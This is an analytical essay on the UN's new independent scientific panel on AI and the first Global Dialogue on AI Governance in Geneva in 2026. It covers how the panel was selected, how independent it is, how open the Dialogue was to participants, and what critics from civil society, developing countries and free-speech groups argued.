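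The American delegate, quoted in the Inquirer, said her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian states might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members. The panel cannot make rules, so it is hard to see what authority her government would be ceding. Her complaint about transparency is stronger. The FAQ lists the selection criteria but does not explain how the UN narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40, and nobody outside the UN system had a formal role in screening them. An independent appointment committee might have helped, even if states and the Secretary-General had jointly chosen its members.

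At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, and the General Assembly can hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and give its views.

This is more independence than scientists have on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments disagreed about how far to follow that model. He represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. His side wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative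 guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts, but richer countries "fervently opposed" any such role. Iran went further than the bloc's position as Oweke describes it, saying that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", as Rahimi-Midani reports.

Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states writes the rules. The Panel's freedom was partly unintended, and the Assembly could take it away when it reviews the arrangement.

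Governments agreed more easily that the experts needed protection from technology companies and from the UN itself, but the results on both counts are mixed. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. He also reports that states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on expertise from across the UN. Yet Gill and his office now coordinate it, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. According to the FAQ, the secretariat only provides support, but the forty experts meet mostly online and have a few months to write a report, so they will depend on whoever organises their work.

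They had about four months before the Geneva meeting, where they presented a preliminary report. IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, says the report's main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growth and capabilities. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, notes the Panel's related concern that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act on it. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce an assessment. An annual report is an obvious way to get evidence to policymakers sooner, but it leaves other scientists much less time to check the drafts.

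### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary. The co-chairs of the first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, were the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador.

The preparations were more open than the resolution required. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) reports that the co-chairs held closed consultations with states and public ones that anybody could join, and asked for written suggestions on how the meeting should work. Civil society groups sent more submissions than any other kind of stakeholder, and over half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). The co-chairs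 also invited both governments and stakeholders to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions (Digital Watch, *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). The practical arrangements were poorer, because groups that had offered to run side events learned only shortly before the meeting whether they had a place, which is a bigger problem for a small organisation in Nairobi than for a company with an office in Geneva.

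More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 non-governmental and international organisations. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows two hours scheduled on the first morning for the governmental plenary and one hour for the multistakeholder plenary. The afternoon sessions were more mixed. A United Nations transcript describes a format in which a panel spoke first, followed by states and stakeholders who had signed up in advance. Zach Lampell, a lawyer at the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, spoke in the session on human rights, and the centre published his remarks in *Human Rights and AI Governance* (Lampell, 2026).

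In this respect the Dialogue resembles the IGF, but two diplomats, rather than a multistakeholder group like the IGF's, had the final say over the topics and the summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* classes the Dialogue as multistakeholder but only "partly open", and points out that the summary carries less political weight because states do not negotiate it. The lack of negotiation also helps outsiders, because a government that dislikes a civil society group's point cannot hold up the summary until the co-chairs delete it.

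The co-chairs have since published their summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as closing AI divides, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and promoting international and multistakeholder cooperation. Few governments would object to any of these. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

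### Is a seat worth having?

Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by saying that it gave "every country a seat at the table" for the first time, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Giving every country a seat is the best argument for the design. Pielemeier and colleagues recall that the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 were small and drew heavily on rich countries and technology companies. The summit in India in February 2026 was much broader. Countries don't need an invitation to take part at the UN, but a summit's host government can invite whom it likes, and the next host may choose differently.

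Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, adds that many developing countries have lived under international tax and debt rules that others wrote, and want to avoid this with AI. He also argues that scientific findings can become irrelevant to policy if governments have no part in producing them. The IPCC partly supports this, since governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved. But the argument fits the AI panel only loosely. Governments appoint its members and then have no say over the text, so they may feel little ownership of a report they dislike. The United States voted against the appointments and, by Aneja and Gupta's account, stayed outside the Dialogue or on its margins. The process is less universal than the attendance figures suggest, since the country with the most important AI companies has largely abandoned it.

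In Geneva, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Aneja and Gupta make a similar complaint on behalf of civil society. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of AI's harms, and that another discussion does not oblige anyone to act. They found little in the Panel's report or the Dialogue about which companies and governments were responsible. They want a formal way for civil society's evidence to inform the Dialogue's conclusions, as well as disclosure duties and enforceable limits for companies and governments.

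Pielemeier and colleagues are more cautious about enforcement. They think WSIS succeeded partly because it did not try to write a treaty or centralise rule-making, and that the Dialogue should build on the IGF's network of national and regional meetings. They concede that WSIS has also produced few tangible results. Keeping the Dialogue weak prevents governments from using it to make rules without the advocates of multistakeholder governance, but it also means those advocates gain less from taking part.

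Isabelle Anzabi, a colleague of Badiei's at The Future of Free Speech, raised the objection about free expression, writing under her own name. In *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, Anzabi (2026) fears that governments will use words such as "safety" and "public good" to justify controlling what AI systems say. A Turkish court blocked content from the chatbot Grok in July 2025 after it produced insults to the president, and India now gives platforms three hours to remove AI-generated content that the government has flagged as unlawful. Anzabi wanted the co-chairs' summary to name free expression, and the Dialogue to affirm the international human rights law test that a restriction on speech must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary to achieve it. The Freedom Online Coalition gave a similar warning about censorship, according to the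 CADE's page *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*.

Turkey and India did these things without help from the UN, and the Dialogue cannot authorise or forbid them. The greater danger is that vague language in a UN document would give such measures some respectability. That harm is real but modest, and if governments are going to agree on language anyway, it is a reason for free speech groups to take part.

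In the same week as the Dialogue, ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. It has no members from civil society or universities, and an open letter objected that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone. The commission is separate from the Dialogue and cannot make rules either. But it shows that a UN agency can give companies privileged access without giving the same access to civil society or universities, which is what the Global Digital Justice Forum feared from multistakeholder bodies.

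The most important decisions about the Dialogue are still to come. After the New York meeting, its co-chairs will hold consultations in which governments alone will agree on priorities for international AI governance. They must take account of the two summaries and of "contributions from other stakeholders". The result will go to the review of the compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. At that review, the General Assembly could renew the Panel and the Dialogue, let them lapse, or start work on a treaty.
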